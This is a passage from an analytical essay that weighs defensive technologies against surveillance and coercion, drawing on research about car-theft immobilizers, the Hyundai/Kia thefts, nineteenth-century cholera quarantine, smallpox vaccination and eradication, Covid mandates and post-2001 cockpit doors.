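| Kind | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
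| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 percent is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette reports that where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gains, but only 13 of the evaluations allowed that comparison.

He argues that offenders don't simply move on because most know only a few ways to commit a crime, feel uneasy in unfamiliar places and need time to learn something new. According to his slides, 94 percent of offenders are opportunists and 6 percent are career criminals, and he expects the opportunists to stop when easy opportunities disappear.

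The evidence has serious gaps, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* to the guide acknowledges some of them. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a loose test. Many evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident answer, and a few claimed displacement or diffusion without giving any data.

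The table also shows that nearly half of the checks concerned nearby places and only 49 concerned a change of method. A two-year evaluation of a few surrounding streets would miss techniques that thieves invent later, as well as burglars who take up online fraud. A separate systematic review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covers 43 studies of crime-control programs in medium-sized and large areas. Displacement was uncommon there too, which partly addresses the concern that small buffer areas miss it. Offenders might still develop new methods over time, and this matters most for the comparison with catastrophic attacks, whose planners may have years to look for a way around a defense.

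### Engine immobilizers

The engine immobilizer is the best-studied form of target hardening. Potter and Thomas, in *Engine Immobilisers*, describe it as an electronic device that cuts off the ignition, the fuel, the starter or some combination of them. Typically a chip in the key transmits a code, and without the right code the engine won't start. Hot-wiring, which used to be a common way to steal cars, bypasses the ignition lock but doesn't supply the code.

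In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that made immobilizers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with immobilizers rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. In the United States, which had no such rule, about a third of the cars on the road had immobilizers by 2010, compared with almost 90 percent in the Netherlands.

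The directive applied to every new car, whatever its risk, which gave researchers an unusually good test of immobilizers. Comparisons of cars with and without a security device are normally misleading, because careful owners buy more security and because cars with newer devices are younger, and age affects the risk of theft. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch government records of every stolen car from 1995 to 2008 to study 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-Class. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so Van Ours and Vollaard could separate its effect from differences between models, car ages and calendar years. They dropped models such as the Peugeot 205, whose replacement by the 206 coincided with the new device, because a redesign could have changed the theft rate by itself.

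In an early version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016), cars with immobilizers were stolen about half as often as comparable cars without them. That version gives the difference as 72 percent, but the figure is a coefficient of −0.72 on a logarithmic scale, which means a reduction of 1 − *e*^−0.72, or 51 percent. Part of the gap arose because thieves turned to older cars. Converted in the same way, the estimates imply that thefts of cars without the device rose by about 30 percent once protected versions were on sale, while cars with the device were stolen 37 percent less than cars had been before. The 30 percent estimate is imprecise and barely distinguishable from zero. The published version puts the reduction in theft at 40 percent after allowing for displacement.

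The device is also cheap. According to the published version, preventing one theft takes 34 immobilizers at €50 each, or €1,700. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates that a theft costs society about €5,000 to €12,000. Displacement also fades as owners scrap their older cars, although replacing nearly the whole fleet takes around 25 years. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that car thieves had turned to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was falling too.

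Protecting one car is more likely to put others at risk if thieves can tell which cars are protected. Van Ours and Vollaard cite research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a hidden tracker that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it makes car theft in general less profitable and also protects owners who never bought it. Immobilizers are hidden too, but a thief could guess whether a Dutch car had one from its license plate, which shows roughly how old the car is.

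The estimated effect also differed greatly between cheap and expensive cars. In the two cheapest classes, immobilizers cut theft by about half. In the most expensive class, which thieves had been targeting about four times as often as small city cars, the estimated cut was only 15 percent and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dutch police investigators offered a likely explanation: joyriders and people who needed a ride home after a night out took cheap cars off the street and gave up when hot-wiring failed, while professionals who stole to order kept going.

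Professional thieves stole keys from showrooms, restaurant coats and owners' homes, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. Only a minority of thieves seem to have switched to such methods, and carjacking stayed very rare. After about ten years, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard's data end in 2008, about when this began. They note that making every manufacturer install the same device is risky, since every thief then has a reason to work on defeating it.

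In most industrialized countries, crime began a long fall in the early to mid-1990s. In 2011, Graham Farrell, Andromachi Tseloni, Nick Tilley and Jen Mailley proposed that better and more widespread security was a main cause, an idea they called the security hypothesis. Their evidence came from vehicle theft in two countries, where immobilizers and central locking appeared especially effective. They also suggested that the fall in car theft might have reduced other crime, including violence.

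Van Ours and Vollaard are skeptical of the data behind this work. It relied partly on a British survey in which 46 percent of cars had immobilizers in 2006–07, when the true figure was at least 70 percent. The survey undercounted them because people don't notice a device that works silently and comes with the car. Earlier studies also compared older and newer cars without isolating the immobilizer from other changes. The Dutch result supports the hypothesis for car theft in countries that required the device, but it supports the wider claim much less. Car theft also fell steeply in the United States, where most cars still lacked an immobilizer, so something else must have contributed there.

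### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Hyundai and Kia provided a reverse test because many of their cars lacked immobilizers. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that analyzes claims from American car insurers, found that the device was standard on only 26 percent of their 2015 model lines, compared with 96 percent of other makers'.

For years this made little difference. According to HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), theft claims for the two brands before 2020 were close to the average for all makes, which was below three claims a year per 1,000 insured cars. Then videos on social media taught people how to start the cars without a key. HLDI (2021) estimated that the rate of theft claims for Hyundais and Kias in 2021 was more than 30 times the 2019 rate in Wisconsin and more than 10 times the 2019 rate in Colorado. The surge spread to more states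 and model years, and the most vulnerable cars at times had over 37 claims per 1,000, more than twelve times the average for all makes.

The cars were the same ones that thieves had mostly ignored, but more people now knew how to steal them. The surge therefore resembles, on a small and non-lethal scale, Bostrom's fear that one careless publication could open a vulnerability within days. It also complicates the lesson about immobilizers, because a missing defense may do no harm for years and then a great deal of harm very quickly.

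In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update. If the driver locks an updated car with the key fob, it starts only with the key in the ignition. Updated cars also get a window sticker to warn off thieves. Some of the cheapest versions can't take the update because they have no alarm system. Kia developed a part that reinforces the ignition lock in those cars, Automotive Dive reported.

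HLDI compared cars with and without the update in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for factors including model, state, registered vehicles per square mile and driver's age. Updated cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before finding that the car wouldn't start. Target hardening can leave the owner with a broken window and steering column even when it prevents the theft.

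Owners chose whether to get the update, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Those who got it may have been more careful in general and parked in safer places, which would exaggerate the benefit. Owners in neighborhoods with many thefts may also have been quicker to get it, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

Claims fell sharply on cars without the update too. By December 2024, theft claims for all eligible cars were about 70 percent below their mid-2023 peak, although only about 40 percent of the cars had received the update. A 46 percent drop in claims on 40 percent of the cars would lower the total by only about 18 percent. The share of surviving cars with the update was higher than 40 percent, because HLDI's count of eligible cars includes some that owners had scrapped. But even in the place with the highest uptake, 73 percent of Hyundais, the same calculation gives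 only 34 percent. The rest of the fall may be diffusion of benefits, as thieves learned that they could no longer start many of these cars. A fad may also have passed, or owners may have bought steering-wheel locks. HLDI's data don't show which explanation is right.

The wave of Hyundai and Kia thefts was large enough to affect national totals. American vehicle thefts fell from 1.02 million in 2023 to 850,708 in 2024, with thefts of Hyundais and Kias down 37.5 percent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures*. Total thefts fell again to 659,880 in 2025, but the Hyundai Elantra was still the most-stolen car in the country, as Strong reports in *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*. A fix that requires millions of owners to visit a dealer leaves many cars exposed for years, whereas European buyers got cars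 with immobilizers already installed.

### Keyless theft and the British ban on devices

Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is nearby. In a relay attack, one thief holds a device close to the owner's front door to pick up the key's signal, and an accomplice beside the car passes it on. Because the code is genuine, the immobilizer lets the engine start. Other thieves use emulators, which imitate a key, or jammers, which block the signal that locks the doors.

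Newer cars can become more attractive to thieves than older ones. HLDI (2025) found that in the United States in 2024, the rate of theft claims for 2016–24 Chevrolet Camaros was five to nine times a baseline set by the 2015 model, while the rate for older Camaros stayed below that baseline. In the Netherlands in the 1990s, by contrast, thieves turned to older cars.

The United Kingdom responded by banning the tools. It was already illegal to use a jammer or relay to steal a car, but not to own one, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, possess, import, adapt, supply or offer to supply such a device, with a maximum sentence of five years. Auto Express notes that a person caught with one has to prove that they neither intended nor suspected any criminal use. The police therefore don't have to catch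 somebody in the act, but the burden of proof also falls on locksmiths and security researchers.

The Act had received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, by the beginning of May 2026, but it takes effect in stages under its section 255, which determines when prosecutors can use the device offense. Auto Express treats the offense as already in force, as does *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from NVCRP, a British partnership against vehicle crime. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's briefing for police, warned in July 2026 that the Act was not fully in force and that some provisions still needed regulations.

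DWF is clear that another new power does apply. In urgent cases, police may now enter premises without a warrant to seize stolen goods that electronic tracking has located there. The tracker follows the victim's own car or phone, so this is far from monitoring the population. But the power lets police search people's homes without a judge's prior approval, and DWF expects early scrutiny of it for that reason.

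The failure of one defense therefore brought back some coercion, aimed mainly at a smaller group. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle security testing center, attributes most of the country's vehicle theft to organized gangs, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). That fits the Dutch pattern, in which immobilizers stopped casual thieves far better than professionals. The remaining thieves may also be easier to investigate, since gangs have to buy equipment and sell cars, and each transaction leaves a trail.

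### Why cars may be a poor guide to catastrophes

A 40 percent reduction in car theft is an excellent result. In 1995 thieves took about one Dutch car in 200, and a country can tolerate 60 percent of that rate. For the hypothetical pathogen in the interception calculation above, a 40 percent reduction in deaths would only lower the share of attempts police must stop from 99.9 to 99.8 percent.

Because car thefts are frequent, people could also learn quickly which defenses worked. Van Ours and Vollaard had thousands of stolen cars to compare, and HLDI could see within months which Hyundais thieves were still taking. Defenses against rare disasters take much longer to evaluate. If an attack succeeds on average once every ten years, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none for thirty years, so a government that installed a new defense would need thirty years without a successful attack to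 be 95 percent confident that it had reduced the rate at all. Meanwhile, attackers could be developing a way around the defense, as car thieves did with relay devices, and nobody would know until they used it.

Most of the reassuring evidence about displacement depends on offenders who give up when a crime becomes inconvenient. A member of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is more like the professional who stole expensive cars despite the immobilizer, except that no added difficulty will persuade him to look for easier money elsewhere. Displacement is also far more harmful in his case. A thief who turns from a protected car to an old one still takes only one car, and the total number of thefts may fall. But if someone with a deadly pathogen turns from a protected city to an unprotected one, the protection has saved the first city and perhaps nobody else. Partial coverage, such as an update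 on 40 percent of cars, may do little against an attacker who can choose among the other 60 percent.

Still, the American thefts show that the number of people who commit a crime depends partly on how easy it is. In Wisconsin, the rate of theft claims rose thirtyfold in two years when stealing cars became easier. Most of the new thieves had presumably been willing to take a car before but hadn't known how. Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of willing people would help much, because halving it removes only a small part of the risk. But if a defense keeps a catastrophic weapon as difficult to obtain as a car with an immobilizer was to steal in 1999, it could similarly stop a large share of curious, impulsive and unskilled people. The police would be left with a few capable and patient people, who, unlike car thieves, have nothing to sell.

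## Sanitation, vaccination and quarantine

Public health looks like the best historical case for protecting people instead of controlling them. In 1831, soldiers were sealing European borders against cholera. By the end of the century, a healthy passenger from an infected port could land in London and go home the same day. People usually credit clean water for this change, and vaccines for similar progress against smallpox. There is much truth in this, but Britain gave up quarantine before its doctors fully trusted the water supply, and some parents went to prison under the law that made smallpox vaccination compulsory.

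### Cordons against cholera

Cholera can kill a healthy adult within a day, and when it reached Europe in 1830 doctors had no effective treatment. Officials returned to the methods they had used against plague. As *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* recounts, ports turned away ships from infected regions. Towns quarantined healthy travelers who had come from those regions or been in contact with infected people, and forced the sick into isolation stations called lazarettos. According to Baldwin's *Contagion and the State in Europe*, Russia, Austria and Prussia went furthest. They sealed their borders, isolated travelers and the sick, and posted troops along sanitary cordons, lines that nobody could cross without permission.

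These measures did not keep cholera out, and governments often abandoned them, as *Cholera, Quarantine and the English Preventive System, 1850-1895* (Hardy, 1993) shows. *Cholera in the Russian Sanatory Cordon*, a notice from 1847, reports that the disease broke out that year among the Russian soldiers of a cordon by the Caspian Sea. The measures failed because most people who carry the cholera bacterium have mild symptoms or none, so guards could not identify them, and because the bacterium also travels in water.

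Quarantine also gave people a reason to hide disease. William Collingridge, medical officer of the Port of London, complained in his lectures *Quarantine* (1897) that governments imposed quarantine on the merest suspicion. Ports therefore concealed epidemics to protect their trade, which kept health officials from acting. In Australia, detaining an infected ship cost its owners £2,000 to £3,000. Doctors there missed smallpox or called it chickenpox on eight of sixteen infected vessels, and by the time anyone made the right diagnosis, nobody could trace the passengers. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical digest of 1898, blames the concealment on the detention rules.

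Collingridge was defending the system he ran, and he wrongly held that nobody could still regard cholera and plague as contagious. People do carry cholera from place to place, and one form of plague spreads between them through the air. His point about concealment does not depend on that mistake, because any system that detains people based on what they or their governments report discourages honest reporting.

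### How Britain gave up quarantine

The British objected to quarantine on commercial grounds before they objected on medical ones. As late as 1827, ships from ports east of Gibraltar had to wait in the Medway before they could sail up the Thames. When Parliament debated plague in 1819 and 1824, it heard from colonial officials and other practical men as well as doctors. Zarokostas (2024) explains in *A System Only to Be Defended* that their evidence moved the argument from the nature of the disease to the wider effects of quarantine. From 1851, European states held a series of conferences on a common policy. Most wanted to keep quarantine, but Britain would accept no restriction on trade.

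England still had to keep cholera out. Its last epidemic, in 1866, had exposed two weaknesses, dirty water and unregulated shipping. In 1872 Parliament set up port sanitary authorities, and in 1873 England officially replaced quarantine for cholera with medical inspection. Inspection began badly in July 1873, when the steamship *Iris* landed Danish and Swedish emigrants in London, two of whom had undetected cholera. In the lodging houses of Whitechapel, 28 of 82 people fell ill and 8 died. Harry Leach, the port's first medical officer, then asked shipping brokers for early notice of every emigrant ship and had each one boarded in the Thames estuary, where he could examine everyone without delaying the vessel.

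Hardy describes how port officers on the Tyne came to read the medical press, the daily papers and the shipping news each day for reports of disease abroad. They kept a register of ships bound for the river from infected ports, noting when each ship passed other ports and when they expected it to arrive. They boarded those ships on arrival and questioned the captains. The law gave port officers power to send infectious patients to hospital against their will, disinfect ships and destroy bedding. Captains and crews resented and evaded these powers, so Parliament spelled them out in more detail in 1885.

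From 1890 the medical officer could also require healthy passengers on an infected ship to leave their names and addresses before landing, instead of being detained for days or weeks. He forwarded these details to the health authorities at their destinations, which could keep the passengers under observation for as long as they thought desirable. An editor who printed an account of the system in *The Cholera in New York* italicized the passage on releasing healthy passengers and called the practice dangerous and possibly a mistake.

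During one six-month cholera alarm, according to the medical column *Annotations*, officers in the Port of London inspected 8,773 ships and 42,307 people, and ordered 341 of the ships to be cleaned. This was preventive surveillance, but it covered only arrivals by sea and lasted only as long as the disease might take to appear.

It is unclear how much of Britain's success against cholera came from inspectors and how much from sewers, because nobody tested what would happen without one or the other. Sanitary reformers regarded inspection as a first line of defense and clean towns as the real one. Hardy agrees that better water and drainage made a large contribution, but notes that typhoid, which spreads through water much as cholera does, persisted in parts of the country into the 1890s, so cholera could still have spread there. Britain was also lucky that cholera did not reach the Baltic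 ports in the 1880s. In 1892 it reached Hamburg, where it caused 16,956 recorded cases and 8,605 deaths in three months. Between 1892 and 1897 ships brought 118 cases into the Port of London, and no epidemic followed. In terms of the interception formula, inspectors reduced the number of infections that got ashore, and waterworks reduced the chance that any one of them would start an outbreak.

Conferences at Venice in 1892 and Dresden in 1893 adopted the English techniques as the basis of international rules, and Britain repealed its quarantine law in 1896. But quarantine survived, and in January 1898 the editorial *The Recrudescence of Quarantine* lamented that officials in Bombay were using quarantine camps against plague and that the US Congress was considering a stricter quarantine bill.

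### Politics or geography

In 1948 the medical historian Erwin Ackerknecht offered a political explanation for these differences. Early in the nineteenth century, he argued, the evidence for and against contagion was evenly balanced, so other interests decided which view prevailed. Absolutist and conservative states believed in contagion and imposed quarantine, which put the community ahead of the individual. Liberal states, whose merchants hated quarantine, blamed disease on filth and built drains. If he was right, sanitation was partly a result of a free society, and better drains would not by themselves have made a government give up its cordons.

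Other historians doubted the division into two camps. *Politics, ideology, and medical theory* discusses the work of Christopher Hamlin, who thought it oversimplified. Most doctors of the period held some mixture of the two views. Baldwin's objection goes further because he follows government policy on several diseases over a century. By the 1890s Germany had sided with Britain against France, which now wanted strict quarantine in the Middle East. Scandinavian countries stopped regulating prostitution and instead made everyone with syphilis accept treatment, under threat of forced hospitalization. Britain eventually made vaccination voluntary, while Germany required all its citizens to be vaccinated and later revaccinated. A country's position on the scale from liberal to authoritarian predicts these choices poorly.

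Baldwin puts more weight on where a country lay in the path of epidemics. Hardy, in her review of *Peter Baldwin, Contagion and the State in Europe, 1830-1930*, writes that states on the eastern edge met cholera first, when it was new and terrifying, and took drastic measures that they moderated with experience. By the time cholera reached Britain, quarantines elsewhere had clearly damaged economies, made people miserable and provoked violent protest without stopping the disease. Baldwin also reverses Ackerknecht's direction of cause. According to the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's *Comparing Pandemics (Part Two)*, he holds that what states learned from epidemics shaped their political traditions.

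Baldwin's account explains the changes over time much better, but it doesn't rule out the influence of Ackerknecht's merchants, since a trading island had both the geography and the commercial motive. Neither account makes technology the main reason for dropping quarantine. England abandoned quarantine for cholera in 1873, a decade before Robert Koch identified the bacterium in Egypt and India and while experts still disputed how the disease spread. Trade had made quarantine too expensive to keep, and officials then found a cheaper way to watch for the disease.

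### What clean water achieved

American cities provide better evidence on how waterworks affected mortality, because they began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times. In *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller used those differences to estimate this effect in 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. EPOnline's *Article focuses on impact of clean water* (2005) reports their estimates that each dollar spent returned about $23 and that each year of life saved cost about $500.

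Other economists later checked those figures. Anderson, Charles and Rees, in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, found transcription errors in 79 of the 410 infant death counts. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by two-thirds. The estimated effect on total deaths also halved when they used the Census Bureau's population estimates, according to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*. Their own larger study, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), linked filtration to an 11 to 12 percent reduction in infant mortality, but found no sign that chlorination, sewage treatment or bacterial standards for milk had contributed to the decline. Anderson, Charles and Rees suspect that better food and living conditions caused most of it, but call this an educated guess.

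Cutler and Miller had already published a correction, *Erratum*, in which they admitted miscalculating the shares from estimates made on a logarithmic scale. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) replied to the new criticism, accepting the data errors and a smaller effect on infants. They still calculate that filtration explains 38 percent of the fall in total mortality in their cities, down from 43 percent. The dispute over total mortality remains open, but the estimated effect on infants has clearly shrunk, and only one of the measures that cities paid for has solid support.

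The revision matters less for quarantine than it might seem, because most of the deaths in these data had nothing to do with epidemics that quarantine at a port could have stopped. Nobody seriously disputes that filtration reduced waterborne disease, and one estimate is that it cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40 percent. That is a good result for a defense that requires nothing of the people it protects, but, like the similar fall in Dutch car theft, it is too small to let a government stop looking for cases.

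### Compulsion at home

Sanitation intruded on people because it regulated the homes they lived in. This blurs a distinction Baldwin quotes, that quarantine tried to control people while sanitation targeted property. Sanitary inspectors entered homes, ordered owners to clear nuisances, and tried to impose middle-class habits on the poor. Port officers had the same authority over a ship that inspectors on land had over a house.

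Compulsory notification required the doctor or the head of the household to tell the local authority when somebody had a listed disease. This gave the state the address of every reported patient, though it no longer stopped everybody at the border. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* recounts that by 1899 notification was the law in Britain and health officers were tracing contacts.

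Vaccination brought the most direct compulsion. An Act of 1853 required parents in England and Wales to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox. An Act of 1867 let magistrates fine parents repeatedly, and from 1871 every local board had to employ a vaccination officer. Parents who didn't pay could lose their furniture or go to prison. After years of protest and a Royal Commission, the Act of 1898 exempted parents who convinced magistrates that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child. This "conscience clause" brought the phrase "conscientious objector" into common use. An Act of 1907 replaced the hearing with a declaration, and compulsion ended in 1948.

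Vaccination gave states a reason for compulsion that water filtration didn't. A city can filter its water in one place and protect everyone who drinks it, but a vaccine has to go into each person, and anyone who refuses can benefit from other people's immunity without contributing to it. Baldwin compares compulsory vaccination law to making free riders buy a ticket. If a defensive technology must be in place wherever an attacker might strike, and that includes people's bodies, the state will have a motive to make it compulsory.

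### The Leicester method

Magistrates in Leicester had prosecuted thousands of parents under the law that made smallpox vaccination compulsory, and in 1885 a huge crowd marched against it. The local board then stopped enforcing the law, and within a few years hardly any Leicester babies were vaccinated. The town relied instead on what became known as the Leicester method. Doctors reported each smallpox case at once, officials took the patient to an isolation hospital and disinfected the home, and the patient's contacts stayed in quarantine until the risk of falling ill had passed.

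James Grey Glover, a doctor who had investigated Leicester for the *Lancet*, thought the town's boasts misleading. In *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), he reported that the medical officer, the inspectors, the nurses and the other people in an infected household were all revaccinated. He called this a cordon of revaccinated people around every case. Glover noted that household members were also compelled to isolate themselves, though not by law.

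The results are mixed. *Vaccination in the Light of the Royal British Commission* reprints an exchange in which a witness told the Royal Commission that smallpox had been low in Leicester, but also in many other towns. When the disease did arrive, vaccination plainly reduced deaths among patients. According to *Progress in Medicine*, 1 of 178 vaccinated patients died (0.6 percent), against 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients (12.4 percent). Age probably explains part of the gap, since the unvaccinated were mostly young children, who died of smallpox more often.

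In the year to February 1905, local authorities reported 8,229 smallpox cases in England and Wales, 262 of them in Leicester, according to *Small-Pox* (1905). Leicester had about 3 percent of the cases but well under 1 percent of the population. London, twenty times Leicester's size, had 455 cases, and Gateshead, half Leicester's size, had 373. The comparison is crude, because towns differed in crowding and in how often travelers brought the disease in, but it does rule out the strongest claims on either side, that Leicester suffered a catastrophe or that it was unusually safe.

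Compulsory vaccination applied to every baby born in the town, perhaps 6,000 a year. The Leicester method affected the households of a few hundred patients in a bad year, but it placed a much heavier burden on them. It also relied on the vaccine to protect the staff who handled patients and the older residents vaccinated before 1885.

Isolation also needed spare hospital capacity. *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1904) summarizes the Royal Commission's warning that isolation works only if a hospital is always ready, that a hospital adequate in ordinary years might be too small in an epidemic, and that crowding patients together could itself spread the disease. *Annotations* (1911) reports that London contained an outbreak that year only with "enormous labour and expense in tracing contacts". It compares London unfavourably with Germany, which had compulsory vaccination and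 revaccination and fewer cases in a year than London had just had in a month. *A Question of Contact Isolation* (1920) records that London officials were still arguing that year about how strictly to supervise contacts. The county council wanted some of them under close supervision for 16 to 18 days, in a shelter if necessary, while the borough of Camberwell preferred to send an inspector to their homes.

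### Why eradication meant finding cases

The campaign to eradicate smallpox ended up using something close to Leicester's approach, with a much better vaccine. When the World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The organization planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country.

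The number comes from a simple calculation. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than

1 − 1/5 = 80%

of the people a patient meets are immune. Mass vaccination tries to reach that share everywhere, because nobody knows where the next patient will be. But a national average of 80 percent can hide slums and villages where hardly anybody is immune, and the disease persisted in parts of India where coverage was well above the target.

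In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak with too little vaccine for the region. He asked missionaries to report by radio which villages had cases, then vaccinated people around those cases and in the places the patients' families were likely to visit. The outbreak stopped, although more than half the region's people were still unvaccinated. The method became known as surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination. In public health, "surveillance" means systematically looking for cases of a disease.

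In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, mass vaccination has to leave 40 million immune. If the disease is active in 1,000 places, health workers can vaccinate 500 people around each with 500,000 doses, one-eightieth as many. They still have to reach more than 80 percent of the people each patient would otherwise infect, but they need far less vaccine because information about patients lets them work out roughly who those people are.

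Smallpox suited this method unusually well. It produces a rash that anybody can recognize, it has no healthy carriers, and patients rarely infect others before they are visibly ill. Vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevents the disease. Cholera has none of these features, and Covid lacks most of them.

In India, from 1973, health workers searched from house to house with photographs of the rash, and the program paid rewards for reporting cases. Guards stood outside infected homes to keep patients in and make sure visitors were vaccinated. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (Greenough, 1995) describes teams that forced their way into houses and vaccinated people who resisted. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Countries could then stop vaccinating, and the compulsion and searches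 ended. Smallpox is the only case in this history in which a defense removed the need for enforcement altogether, although the campaign needed more enforcement in its last few years than before.

### Covid vaccines and Covid rules

Covid tested how quickly a vaccine can replace restrictions on movement. Researchers agree that the vaccines saved many lives but disagree widely about how many. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) used a transmission model to estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in one year. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimated about 2.5 million over four years, assuming lower death rates among the infected and a smaller benefit from the vaccines.

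Vaccination meant that Covid-19 could spread with far fewer deaths, and many governments relaxed their rules for that reason. England lifted most legal restrictions in July 2021, when about two-thirds of adults had received two doses. China kept locking down cities until December 2022, even though it had fully vaccinated about 90 percent of its people. Too many of its oldest citizens, who were the most likely to die, had missed their boosters.

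The vaccines were much worse at stopping transmission. *Effect of Covid-19 Vaccination on Transmission of Alpha and Delta Variants* (Eyre et al., 2022) used English testing records to measure how often infected people passed the virus to their contacts. Vaccinated people infected fewer contacts at first, but twelve weeks after a second dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, they passed on Delta about as often as unvaccinated people. The benefit of the Pfizer vaccine had also shrunk considerably by then.

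This weakened the case for new restrictions based on vaccination status, which the vaccine had made possible. France and Italy required a certificate for restaurants, trains and eventually many jobs, though recent infection or, at first, a negative test also counted. In November 2021 Austria confined unvaccinated people to their homes except for essential trips, and a week later it locked down everyone. It made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, suspended the law in March before fining anyone, and repealed it that summer.

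Vaccine certificate requirements increased vaccination. Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, compared Canadian provinces that announced them at different times and found that weekly first doses rose by more than 60 percent after an announcement. They estimate that by the end of October 2021 the requirements had raised the vaccinated share of people aged 12 and over by up to 5 percentage points in Canada, 8 in France and 12 in Italy.

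The evidence from American states is less encouraging. Rains and Richards (2024), in *US State Vaccine Mandates Did Not Influence COVID-19 Vaccination Rates*, compared states that imposed mandates with states that banned them. They found no difference in first vaccinations, and lower uptake of Covid boosters and flu vaccines in the states with mandates. State mandates mostly covered particular workers, such as hospital staff, while French and Italian certificates covered anybody who wanted to eat out, which may explain much of the difference in results. In England, care homes for the elderly lost about 3 to 4 percent of their workers when vaccination became a condition of employment, according to Girma and Paton (2024) in *COVID-19 Vaccines as a Condition of Employment*. The government revoked the rule in March 2022, four months after it took effect.

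## Aircraft security after 2001

After 2001, governments introduced both a defense against hijacking and a surveillance system. The defense was a reinforced cockpit door, which protects against hijackers whether or not they have been identified. Governments use the surveillance system to decide who may board.

### A locked door as a damage cap

Before September 11, 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, most of whom wanted to bargain or to reach another country. The pilot would land the plane and negotiations would begin. The 19 al-Qaeda hijackers intended to use the aircraft as weapons. They flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, killing nearly 3,000 people. A fourth plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field after passengers who had heard about the other attacks fought back.

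In January 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted standards for cockpits that resist forced entry and small firearms, according to the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023). Airlines had until April 2003 to fit more than 6,000 planes with cockpit doors that met the standards, and foreign airlines flying to the United States had to fit them too.

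Hijackers who can't get through the locked cockpit door can kill the people on board, about 300 on a large jet, but they can't steer the plane into a building. The *Recommendation Report* (2025) from an FAA advisory committee lists eight crashes in populated areas between 1945 and 2025. None killed more than 12 people on the ground, though nobody was aiming those planes at a crowded target. The door therefore cuts the worst case from thousands of deaths to a few hundred, and the pilots don't need to know who is outside or why. They do have to keep the door shut even if hijackers start killing passengers.

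According to the FAA, no intruder has breached a flight deck since 2001. This is weak evidence that reinforced cockpit doors work, because only one attack of this kind had occurred before they were installed, and passengers became more willing to fight back on the day of that attack.

### Doors against air marshals

The United States also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, from 33 to several thousand. In 2008 an engineer and a political scientist compared the two measures. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, used the formula

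cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (expected deaths per year × share of risk removed)

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the security measures added after 2001, an attack like September 11 would happen once every ten years, causing an average of about 300 deaths a year. They credited intelligence, airport screening and other checks before boarding with removing half the risk. They divided the other half equally among reinforced cockpit doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, so each would remove 16.67 percent of the risk. But marshals can only help on the flights they take, which are estimated at about 5 percent of the total. Stewart and Mueller generously assumed 10 percent, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

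Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the seats that airlines give them, or $180 million per life saved. US regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

The assumed rate of attacks is little more than a guess, but it doesn't affect the ranking. It appears in both calculations and cancels out, leaving marshals 225 times as expensive per life saved at any rate. It does affect whether each measure is worth its cost:

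| Repeats of September 11 without new security | Doors, cost per life saved | Marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
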